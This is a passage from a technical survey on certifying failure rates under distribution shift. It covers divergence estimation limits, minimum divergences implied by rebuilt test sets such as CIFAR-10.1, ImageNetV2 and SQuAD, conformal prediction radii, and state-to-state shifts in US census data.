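*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an estimator that converges to the true value of any f-divergence at an explicit rate. The main error term shrinks like N^(−(θ−1)/(2(θ+1))), where θ describes how regular the density ratio is. With θ = 2 that is N^(−1/6), so halving this term takes 64 times as much data. The result assumes the density ratio lies between two positive constants. If the upper constant were known, the density-ratio cap from the last section would already bound the failure probability without estimating the divergence. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via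 Variational Expression* (2025) bounds the probability of large errors in neural and noise-smoothed estimates of Rényi divergences, which are logarithms of the power averages behind the last section's power divergences.

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, trained a small neural network to estimate the density ratio in the normal example from 10,000 points of each distribution. The estimated ratio had the right mean and second moment, within tolerances set beforehand, but its root-mean-square error was 0.127, well above their threshold of 0.05. The true ratio has a standard deviation of 0.53 around its mean of 1, so the error is about a quarter of that. Forcing the estimated ratio to average exactly 1 lowered the error to 0.094.

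An error of 0.127 in the ratio can shift the estimated target failure rate by up to 0.127√p, where p is the source failure rate. For p = 0.05 this is 0.028, and for p = 0.001 it is 0.004, four times the source rate. The error was about 0.065 early in training and then rose. Enabe and Provasi could see this only because they knew the true ratio, which nobody knows for real data.

Their example also shows what chi-square means in practice. Weighting source points by the density ratio lets them stand in for target points, but it reduces the effective sample size to 1/(1 + χ²) of the original. That share is 78% for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, 10.5% for 1.5 and 1.8% for 2. With a shift of 2 standard deviations, 10,000 source points have an effective sample size of about 183.

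Most of these methods use only the inputs, so they miss any change in how the outcome depends on the input. One of the guarantees that Enabe and Provasi tested held less often than promised on two real tabular datasets, and how often it held varied with the size of the shift in labels.

The number of features d limits all of these methods. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that when d is large, even the best estimator's mean squared error shrinks no faster than roughly N^(−2/d) with N samples, so a typical error shrinks no faster than roughly N^(−1/d). This holds even when the densities have bounded support and stay away from zero.

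*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) also proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no lower bound on KL divergence estimated from samples can be both reliable and large. If a fraction 1/N of the source distribution is replaced with the target distribution, a sample of N points from the altered source contains nothing from the replaced part about 37% of the time, and so looks like a sample from the original. Yet the KL divergence between the target and the altered source is at most ln N, however large it was before. A bound that is correct 95% of the time for every source can therefore exceed ln N in at most about 14% of samples from the original source. For N = 10,000, ln N is 9.2. This limit matters little for lower bounds such as 0.021, but it matters for datasets that barely overlap.

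### Upper bounds after adding noise

Hore and Barber avoid their own impossibility result by bounding a different quantity, the "blurred" total variation. This is the total variation between the two distributions after adding random noise of a chosen size h to every point. The upper bound is valid without assumptions and equals the distance between the blurred samples plus a margin. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.017 for 10,000 points from each dataset and 0.055 for 1,000.

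A blurred distance is never larger than the original distance, so it can't simply replace the original in a certificate. It can be used if the system adds the same noise to its readings and its failures depend only on the noisy readings. The system's failure probability can then rise by at most the blurred distance. The randomised classifiers of Kumar and colleagues work in much the same way.

The amount of noise needed depends on the number of features. With little noise, every blurred sample point remains a separate blob and the estimated distance is close to 1, even for identical distributions. Hore and Barber prove that, for data spread through a ball of radius 1, once the number of features is well above the logarithm of the sample size n, no method can give a useful assumption-free upper bound unless the noise is at least of order 1/√(ln n). Their method may still work on data with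 many features if the data lie close to a few directions, because such data behave like data with few features.

### Transport between samples

To estimate a Wasserstein distance, the analyst gives every sample point equal weight and finds the best transport plan from one sample to the other. With more than one feature, this requires solving a matching problem.

Unlike the f-divergences, this distance allows an upper bound under mild assumptions. The distance between the two distributions is at most the distance between the samples plus the distance from each sample to its own distribution. Chen and Paschalidis bound the last two terms when extreme values are rare. For d > 2 features, their bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) with sample size n, so at d = 10, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. The bound also contains unknown constants, so they call it "not of practical use".

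Suppose each record has 100 independent yes/no features, and the distance between two records is the share of features on which they differ. If we draw two samples of 10,000 records from the same distribution, a record in one sample typically differs from its nearest record in the other on about 31 features. No matching can pair records more closely than this, so the estimated Wasserstein distance is at least about 0.31, although the true distance is zero.

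This case also shows that one of the simpler published formulas can fail. For distributions on finitely many points, Chen and Paschalidis quote a radius of B√(2 ln(1/α)/N), where B is the largest distance between any two points and α is the accepted chance of error. For 10,000 records and α = 0.05, this radius is 0.024B. The true distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is more than ten times larger, because most possible records are far from every sampled one.

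Some lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance take less computation than the distance itself. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional distance over many projections, and can't exceed the full distance. Another method computes W₂ from only the mean and covariance of each dataset, as if both were normal. For other distributions, the result is at most the true W₂.

Analysts often measure transport distance between a neural network's outputs instead of raw pixels, because the outputs have fewer dimensions and two photographs of the same kind of object end up close together. This reduces the sampling problem, but the radius is then in the network's units, so the last section's bound needs the margin to failure in those units too. If the network discards details that cause failures, cases on either side of the failure boundary can have the same outputs. Their margin is then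 zero, and even a tiny radius may allow a large rise in failures.

### A radius that covers only sampling error

Many published radii are chosen to cover the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it was drawn from, rather than a shift between datasets. The analyst centres a ball on the sample and makes it large enough that the worst average loss over the distributions within it is probably at least as high as the true average loss.

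*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) shows that a Wasserstein ball around a sample of n points needs a radius of only order 1/√n, whatever the number of features, to guarantee the average loss of a particular family of models. Because the guarantee concerns only that loss, the ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution, which would take a radius of order n^(−1/d) with d features. With 10,000 points and ten features, and leaving constants aside, the radius falls from about 0.4 to 0.01.

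A radius ρ larger than this minimum ρₙ also covers real shifts to targets whose squared distance from the source is at most ρ(ρ − ρₙ). With ρₙ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, that allows a shift of about 0.045. But the result requires losses that change smoothly with the input, so it doesn't apply to a failure indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1. Beyond a critical radius, the bound is also vacuous because the worst case is the largest possible loss.

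Chen and Paschalidis describe a way to compute the radius from data for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes. The radius is a high quantile of the length of a random normal vector with the same second moments as the features, divided by √N. With ten uncorrelated features scaled to unit variance, N = 10,000 points and 95% confidence, it is about 0.043. Shifting the mean of one feature by half a standard deviation gives a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.5.

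The distance in this method, like the colour-shift distance of Kumar and colleagues, is infinite between points with different labels, so even a chance difference in the share of positive cases puts the true source distribution outside the ball. The radius is meant to be large enough that some distribution in the ball is consistent with the true regression coefficients, and it is, but it does not measure how far away the next dataset is likely to be.

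## Test sets rebuilt by the same recipe

A second test set built from the same instructions resembles the original more closely than the data most systems will meet in use. Researchers have rebuilt several well-known test sets, and most models do worse on the new versions. The change in a model's error rate implies a minimum divergence between the two versions, and a divergence ball around the original needs at least that radius to include even a careful copy.

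### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built twice

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Its makers drew them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out suitable ones. Recht and colleagues built a new test set from the same collection. Every CIFAR-10 picture has an exact duplicate there, so they could find the keyword behind each one and match the keyword proportions. This matters because the classes are less ordinary than their names suggest, and the most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth_bomber".

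One author took the students' role and chose about 9,000 candidate images under the original instructions. A second author checked them, as the original researchers had checked the students' work. The team then sampled about 2,000 images and discarded near-duplicates of the originals to produce CIFAR-10.1. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the old test set to 95.5% on the new one, so its error rate nearly tripled. A VGG network, a widely used older design, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. In an earlier report on the same project, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points across a broad range of deep networks.

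For ImageNet, online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given object. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and the grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. Recht and colleagues then assembled three test sets of 10,000 pictures each from one pool of candidates.

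| Version | How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the originals' selection frequencies, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random among those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

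MatchedFrequency is what people usually mean by ImageNetV2, and it produced the drop from 82.9% to 72.2% described earlier. Small choices in how to filter the candidate pictures can shift a dataset as much as rebuilding it did. All three versions contain correctly labelled pictures from the same site, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest, so the total variation distance between those two is at least about 0.14. The best classifier's errors imply a smaller lower bound, 0.107, between the original and MatchedFrequency.

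### Shift or overfitting to the old test set

These lower bounds are valid only if the accuracies on the old test sets were not inflated. Researchers had tuned models on both sets for nearly ten years, which could have raised accuracy on the old images even if the old and new images came from the same distribution.

Recht and colleagues checked whether tuning had inflated the old scores. If it had, the most heavily tuned recent models should have gained little on the new pictures. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. They also reshuffled the old CIFAR-10 training and test pictures into five new splits and retrained three models on each. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out pictures, close to its 93.6% on the official test set and far above its 84.9% on the new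 one, so the official test pictures were not unusually easy for it.

Near-duplicates shared by the training and test data explain a little more of the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the 10,000 old test pictures have a near-duplicate in the training set, and most classifiers get nearly all of these right. Without these pictures, a model with 93% accuracy would score about 92.4%, so the duplicates account for 0.6 points of a drop of about 8.

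Nine graduate students classified the 5% of each CIFAR-10 test set on which models did worst, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new pictures than on the originals. The experiment was small, with only 115 new pictures, but it suggests that whatever changed affects models more than people.

### A bias in matching the pictures

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one containing only coins that always land heads and the other only fair coins. If you flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads each time, the coins you keep have the same record as the rigged ones. But they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

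Selection frequencies have the same problem because they come from about ten workers per picture. Flickr candidates match their labels less well on average than the ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a filter. If a candidate and an original both have a measured frequency of 0.75, the candidate's is more likely to be too high by chance. Matching on measured frequencies therefore gives the new set pictures with lower true frequencies, on average, than the originals.

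Engstrom and colleagues tested this by asking 40 workers about every picture in the new set and a sample of the old one, without saying which set a picture came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Both figures probably rose because the workers were better screened, but the order of the two sets also reversed, as the luck explanation predicts. That explanation also fits the original data, where matching on five workers per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

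They then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new set had the same true selection frequencies as the old one. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-worker measurements cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Noise in these measurements still leaves some bias. A standard correction that estimates this bias by leaving out one worker at a time reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

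The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. With it, each point gained on the old ImageNet set goes with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, down from 1.13. Newer models no longer clearly gain more on the new pictures than on the old, so some of the remaining 3.6-point gap could come from tuning. Some could also come from bias that the correction leaves out. Some workers tick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the old pictures have passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

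For a robust guarantee, though, the correction explains the distance without reducing it. The new pictures still differ from the old ones, and models still fail on them more often. The 3.6-point gap applies to a reweighted version of the new set that nobody collected. It is the better guide to a future dataset that matches the old one in difficulty, while the full gap is the better guide to one filtered with the same noisy procedure.

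A simple model in the same paper shows how far the procedure alone can move a dataset. In the model, the new set is a blend of the old ImageNet distribution and the unfiltered Flickr pool. The Flickr share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With α = β = 2, a case that Engstrom and colleagues plot, and ten workers, the Flickr share is 29% and the total variation distance between the old and new selection frequencies works out at 0.054. With 40 workers, the distance is 0.017.

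### What the drops imply about distance

Recht et al. and Engstrom et al. did not convert these drops into divergences. The table gives the implied minimum divergence, calculated from their published rates and those of the 2025 image model DINOv3. The values leave out sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for error rates on the new sets.

| What fails | Rate on old set | Rate on new set | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
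|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 1.6% | 4.5% | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 7.0% | 15.1% | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| ImageNet, best classifier of 2019 | 17.1% | 27.8% | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
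| ImageNet, best of 2019 if the gap were 3.6 points | 17.1% | 20.7% | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet, a worker does not select the picture | 14.8% | 19.3% | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

"Random features" is an image classification method that predates modern neural networks, and AlexNet is an early deep network. Both give high lower bounds on total variation because weaker models lose more accuracy on the new pictures. All the rows for one dataset, except the hypothetical 3.6-point one, compare the same two distributions, so the largest value in each column applies whichever model one uses. For CIFAR-10, total variation is therefore at least 0.125, even if one's own classifier lost only 2.9 points.

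The last row uses a worker's decision as the event and involves no classifier. The workers weren't trained on the pictures, so memorisation can't have produced the difference. The floor is lower than most of the others but still well above zero.

A large shift can also change the failure rate only slightly. On TopImages, average accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, but the measured selection frequency rose from 0.71 to 0.93. Some of that rise must be due to chance, because Recht and colleagues used the same measurements to choose the pictures. Even so, the workers' judgements probably changed far more than the models' accuracy.

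The largest ImageNet floors are 0.125 for total variation, 0.035 for KL divergence and 0.081 for chi-square. With these as radii, a failure with a one-in-a-million probability under the source could have a probability under the target of up to 0.125, 0.005 or 0.0003, respectively. The true distances may be larger, so these are the lowest bounds the floors allow. Even the chi-square bound is nearly 300 times the source rate. If the gap were only 3.6 points, the bounds would be 0.036, 0.0008 and 0.0001, and the chi-square bound would still be about 100 times the source rate.

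### Comparing the pictures themselves

Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell the old CIFAR-10 pictures from the new ones, using 3,200 pictures, half from each set, and tested them on another 800. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.6%. By the rule from the previous section, that accuracy gives a lower bound of 0.062 on the total variation distance, with an interval from 0 to 0.132.

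Guessing "new" whenever the random-features classifier in the table mislabels a picture would tell the two sets apart better than the networks did. This rule would be right 56% of the time, because the classifier errs on 26.9% of new pictures and 14.4% of old ones. It uses each picture's correct label, which the networks did not have. The networks' low accuracy probably reflects the difficulty of learning a subtle difference from 3,200 examples more than the size of the difference. Adding about 1,000 of the new pictures to a VGG network's training data raised its accuracy at labeling the rest only from 84.9% to between 85.1% and 85.4%.

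A rough estimate of the distance, as opposed to a floor, comes from a model that Recht and colleagues offer to explain why old and new accuracies lie close to a straight line. Each picture has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy removes the curve, so if σ is the same in both sets, every classifier should fall by the same amount on that scale. The published ImageNet accuracies come close to this. The fall is 0.36 for the best classifier, 0.34 for the network ResNet-152, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for an older method with only 35% accuracy.

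A fall of 0.34 means that mean difficulty rose by 0.34√(σ² + 1), which is at least 0.34 standard deviations. Two normal distributions 0.34 standard deviations apart have a total variation distance of 0.135, a KL divergence of 0.058 and a chi-square divergence of 0.12. If σ is 1, these rise to 0.19, 0.12 and 0.26, and the KL divergence is more than three times the floor in the table. The model covers only differences in difficulty, and Recht and colleagues stress that it is an illustration, not the true explanation. But under this model, a distance several times the floor would fit the published accuracies.

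None of this gives a transport radius, since error rates alone put no floor under a Wasserstein distance.

### Choosing a radius without seeing the new data

Someone who needs a radius usually has only the source data. Cauchois and colleagues suggest a way to choose the radius from the variation within that data. They apply the method to prediction sets, which list several possible labels instead of one. Coverage is the probability that the list contains the right label.

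The standard method, called split conformal prediction, starts with data that the model did not train on. Each label gets a score that is high when the model gives the label a low probability. The analyst finds the threshold below which 95% of the correct labels' scores fall, and the prediction set for a new picture contains every label that scores below it. This gives 95% coverage as long as the new data come from the same distribution.

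Cauchois and colleagues raise the threshold to allow for a shift. They pick random directions in input feature space and, along each one, consider subsets that hold at least a share δ of the source data, for instance all the points beyond some cut-off. They raise the threshold until, for nearly all of the directions, even the subset with the worst coverage has 95% coverage. The radius is then the largest at which the new threshold still guarantees 95% coverage. A faster version fits a regression to find one direction in which scores tend to be high, and another uses a classifier to separate the highest half of the scores from the rest.

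The reasoning is that future data may well differ from the source by as much as one part of the source differs from the whole. Cauchois and colleagues call the method well motivated but still heuristic. If every miss falls in one subset with a share δ of the data, the miss rate there is 1/δ times the overall rate, so cutting the overall rate from 5% to 5% × δ is always enough to keep the subset's rate at or below 5%. With δ = 1/3, the value in their test on synthetic data, the reduced overall rate is 1.67%. The chi-square divergence between coins with probabilities 0.0167 and 0.05 is 0.068, so the method can't choose a larger radius than that, however different the future data turn out to be.

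Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on three rebuilt test sets: CIFAR-10.1, the Threshold0.7 version of ImageNetV2, and QMNIST, which adds 50,000 images to the MNIST handwritten digits. In each case they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a random 70% of the original data and used the other 30% to set the threshold. Averaged over 20 random splits, the standard prediction sets covered the right label 88% of the time on CIFAR-10.1, against a target of 95%, and 80% of the time on ImageNetV2, against a target of 90%. The sets also fell short on QMNIST, where the researchers expected a smaller failure because classifiers lose less accuracy there.

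These shortfalls also imply minimum divergences, if a miss counts as the failure:

| Rebuilt set | Miss rate on source | Miss rate on new set | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5% | 12% | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.103 |
| ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.111 |

Memorisation is a weaker objection here than for published accuracies, because the network did not train on the pictures that set the threshold. The ImageNet row also shows how much the choice of event matters. On Threshold0.7, top-1 accuracy falls by only 3.2 points on average, but coverage falls by 10 points. The comparison is inexact because the accuracy figure uses ImageNet's official validation pictures as the source, while the coverage figure uses a random share of the original data.

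With the ImageNet values as radii, a one-in-a-million failure could have a target probability as high as 0.1 under total variation, 0.006 under KL divergence and 0.0003 under chi-square. Any ball large enough to include the new set would give bounds at least this high.

Prediction sets are much easier to protect because a miss rate of 5% or 10% is already acceptable. Keeping 90% coverage at a chi-square radius of 0.111 requires 96.3% coverage on the source. For CIFAR-10, keeping 95% coverage at a radius of 0.103 requires 98.7% on the source. Raising source coverage means including more labels in each set. All three ways of choosing the radius gave more coverage on the new test sets than the standard method, and Cauchois and colleagues describe the resulting prediction sets as "not substantially larger" than the standard ones.

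Despite the improvement, the CIFAR-10 radius was smaller than the shift. With δ = 1/3, the radius could be at most 0.068, and the shift was at least 0.103. Their theorem still gives some protection, because the guaranteed coverage falls gradually once the true shift exceeds the radius. With a source miss rate of 1.67% and a true chi-square divergence of exactly 0.103, coverage would be at least 94.2%. If the true divergence is larger, the guarantee is lower.

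Coverage is also easier to maintain because the ball only has to contain the distribution of the scores, not of the pictures. In the paper's synthetic test, one of ten input features moves by two standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 2 and a chi-square divergence of about 54, far outside any radius considered here. But when the model is correct, its prediction errors have the same distribution before and after the move, so the distance between the score distributions is zero and coverage stays at 95%. When the model is wrong, the standard intervals lose a lot of coverage, while the robust ones keep theirs over a fairly wide range of model errors.

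A further test used nine tables of real data, which Cauchois and colleagues shifted artificially by giving more weight to points along the direction in which the inputs vary most. They fixed the radius of the divergence ball at 0.01, roughly the median chi-square divergence of these shifts. The robust intervals kept average coverage above 95% on five of the tables, whose divergences were 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65. Average coverage held even for shifts well outside the ball because they did not take the worst form that their size allows. The paper defines chi-square with a factor of ½ in one place and without it in another, so its radius of 0.01 may be 0.02 in the convention used here, which is still far below 3.65.

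### Rebuilt language tests

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension with questions whose answers are stretches of text in a Wikipedia passage. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt its test set four times in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The closest copy uses 48 new articles from the original list of 10,000, in the versions online around June 2016, when the original dataset was published. The other three sets use New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For all four sets, they matched the original passage lengths and had online workers write questions and answers under nearly the same instructions, interface and pay.

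Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 existing models on the new sets. They state their main results in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. SQuAD's other score, exact match, is the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to an accepted one, so one minus exact match is a failure probability. F1 isn't a failure probability, but it still gives a floor because each answer's score is between 0 and 1, and the average of such a score can't change by more than the total variation distance. KL divergence is at least twice the square of the change in average F1, and chi-square at least four times the square, because the variance of a score between 0 and 1 is at most ¼. These two floors hold whatever the models' original scores were, but they are lower than the floors from the full formula.

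| New test set | Average F1 difference, models | F1 drop, people | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | not reported | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| New York Times | 3.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.038 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.140 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Amazon | 17.4 points | 3.0 points | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.121 |

The Wikipedia floor is much lower than any the classifiers gave for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so rebuilding a test set does not have to cause a large drop, at least when the source text, period and question-writing procedure are close to the original. For the other sets, the floors are probably far below the true distances. A reader can usually tell a Reddit post from an encyclopedia article at a glance, so total variation for the Reddit set must be close to 1. KL divergence and chi-square may well be infinite,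 because Miller and colleagues replaced every link in the Reddit posts with a single placeholder word that may never appear in the original Wikipedia passages.

Even the floors are too high to give useful bounds on rare failures. At the Amazon values, a one-in-a-million failure rate could rise to 0.17 under total variation, 0.008 under KL divergence and 0.0003 under chi-square. For the Wikipedia copy, where the floor is very small, the bounds are 0.015, 0.0001 and 0.00003, and the last is still about thirty times the original rate.

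Memorisation is unlikely to explain the SQuAD results. The original test set has never been public, so developers had to submit their models for scoring. If years of submissions had overfitted the models to it, the best models should have stopped improving on the new Wikipedia questions, but scores on the two sets rose together almost linearly. The human scores in the table come from the paper's own authors, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500 training questions with feedback. Their scores on the Reddit and Amazon questions fell far less than the models' did, which suggests that the new questions are not simply bad.

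The problem is more acute for large language models because they learn from vast amounts of web text, which may include published test questions with their answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tests models on GSM1k, a new counterpart to the widely used GSM8k set of school mathematics problems. If models score lower on the new problems than on the old ones, the cause could be a real difference between the two sets, memorised answers, or both.

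Memorised answers alone can produce a large floor where the true distance is zero, as the previous section showed. As one remedy, Recht and colleagues recommend that the makers of future benchmarks collect an extra test set alongside the public one and keep it hidden for several years. If a model scored 90% on the public problems, 80% on the hidden ones and 78% on a rebuilt set, ten points of the drop would come from memorisation or tuning and two from the shift. The total variation floor would then be 0.02 instead of 0.12.

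## United States census and voting records

With census and voting records, the questions stay the same but the people change, because a model or policy developed in one state or city is used in another. This differs from a rebuilt test set, which replaces the items and tries to keep everything else fixed. Researchers have set a Wasserstein radius from census records and a KL radius from voting records by measuring how much the data differ between places.

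The census cases use Folktables, a software package that Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt released in 2021. It turns the American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau, into prediction tasks. Each record describes one person by features such as education, occupation and hours worked. Each task is to predict a yes/no outcome, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000, has a job or has public health insurance.

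### Wasserstein distances between states

Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, considered a developer who has data only from California and wants a guarantee that holds in the other states. They computed the Wasserstein distance between the data for different pairs of states and used the spread of these distances to set the radius, which was about 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for health coverage.

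It isn't clear what share of the pairs these radii cover. Wicker and colleagues call them worst-case values in the text, but in the caption of the figure that plots the distances, they write that they certify up to the upper quartile. If the radius is the upper quartile, about 306 of the 1,225 pairs formed by the 50 states lie further apart than the guarantee allows. Only 49 of the pairs include California, so if California is unusual, a radius based on all pairs may be too small for a model trained there.

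The radii 0.15 and 0.4 depend on how the features are scaled. If each yes/no answer is coded 0 or 1 and the distance is the average move, a radius of 0.4 is enough to change one answer for 40% of people, and 0.15 is enough for 15%. If the distance is instead the square root of the average squared move, the same radii are enough for 16% and about 2%. Sampling noise also inflates the distance between two finite samples, so part of each radius may be noise.

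If nearly everyone were one unit from the nearest failure, a shift within these radii could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to about 0.15 in the employment task and 0.4 in the coverage task.

### A guarantee about unequal treatment

Wicker and colleagues bounded how differently a neural network can treat similar people, rather than a failure probability. People count as similar if they differ only in gender or in features correlated with it. A person's violation is the largest change in the network's output among people within a distance of 0.05 under this notion of similarity. The output is a probability, so the violation runs from 0, for identical treatment, to 1. The certificate is an upper bound on the average violation in any population within the radius.

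To compute it, they draw a box around each person that contains everyone similar, pass the box through the network layer by layer, and measure the width of the range of outputs. To allow for a shift, they enlarge the boxes, with a limit on the average enlargement, and search for the enlargement that makes the average width largest. The limit is the same kind of movement budget as in the braking example.

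The table gives their results at a radius of 0.1, for 1,000 people from the test set. The ordinary network just doesn't take the person's gender as an input. The other was trained to keep the certified bound low.

| Task | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: bound | Trained for the certificate: accuracy | Trained for the certificate: bound | Trained for the certificate: largest value in observed shifts |
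|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 0.006 |
| Health coverage | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 | 0.042 |

The bounds for the ordinary networks are vacuous, but this is not evidence that these networks treat people unfairly, because box methods give loose results for networks that were not trained with them in mind. Training for the certificate makes the bound informative but lowers accuracy by 4 to 9.5 points. A milder form of training, which penalises violations only around the people in the training data, lowers accuracy less but gives weaker bounds. On the income task it reaches 77.1% accuracy and a bound of 0.130.

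The last column is the average violation bound with no movement allowed, computed on data from whichever other place or year gave the worst result. This bound is less than a tenth of the certificate for income and employment, but more than half of it for health coverage.

Both distances that Wicker and colleagues measured between states are larger than 0.1, the radius used in the table, so the table's bounds don't cover those shifts. When they set the radius to the measured distances, the lower bound on the worst-case violation closely followed the worst violations seen in real states, and the upper bound was looser. In a separate test on a small network, the gap between the bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

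By the paper's formula, the sampling error in an average over 1,000 people can reach about 0.043 at 95% confidence, as large as the best bound in the table.

The average violation limits the probability of a large violation. If the average is at most 0.071, at most 14% of people can have a violation of 0.5 or more. For the income task, the limit is 8%. These limits are useful for common problems but far too high for a failure that must stay below one in 1,000. They also don't limit how often a decision flips, since a person whose output is close to the cutoff can get a different decision after a tiny change.

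### Where the loss between states comes from

The certificate covers only shifts in the inputs. This is enough for unequal treatment, which depends only on the network and the inputs. Accuracy also depends on the outcomes, so conditional shift matters more there. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of shifts called WhyShift from three Folktables tasks and two sets of traffic records. They tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations and examined how much of each loss in accuracy came from covariate shift and how much from conditional shift.

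They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two places on a shared population, which gives a type of person a high weight only if that type is reasonably common in both. The loss in accuracy then splits into three steps:

1. from the source population to the shared one, with the source's error rates
2. from the source's error rates to the target's, within the shared population
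3. from the shared population to the target population, with the target's error rates

Covariate shift accounts for steps 1 and 3, and conditional shift for step 2.

Suppose 80% of people in the source live in towns and 20% in the country, with error rates of 10% and 20%. In the target, half live in towns and half in the country, with error rates of 20% and 40%. The overall error rate rises from 12% to 30%. In the shared population, town dwellers have a weight proportional to 0.8 × 0.5/(0.8 + 0.5), and country dwellers have a weight proportional to 0.2 × 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5), so the population is 68% town and 32% country. For this population, the average error rate is 13.2% using the source's error rates and 26.3% using the target's. Conditional shift therefore accounts for about 13 of the 18 percentage points of increase, and covariate shift for about 5.

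The weights are unknown for real data, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. The table gives the results for seven natural shifts, using the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The other columns use the same floors as for the SQuAD scores, so a drop of d gives a floor of d for total variation, 2d² for KL divergence and 4d² for chi-square. The last two columns use these floors as radii for a failure whose source probability is one in a million.

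| Shift | Accuracy drop | Share from conditional shift | Minimum KL | Minimum chi-square | Rare failure, KL | Rare failure, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.0030 | 0.00021 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.0028 | 0.00020 |
| Same address a year ago, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.0021 | 0.00017 |
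| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.0069 | 0.00033 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.0066 | 0.00032 |
| Severe traffic accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.0112 | 0.00043 |

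A ball large enough to contain even the mildest of these shifts allows a one-in-a-million failure to become 130 times as likely under chi-square and 1,300 times as likely under KL. Under total variation, the bound on the failure's probability is about equal to the accuracy drop, which ranges from 0.064 to 0.216 across the shifts.

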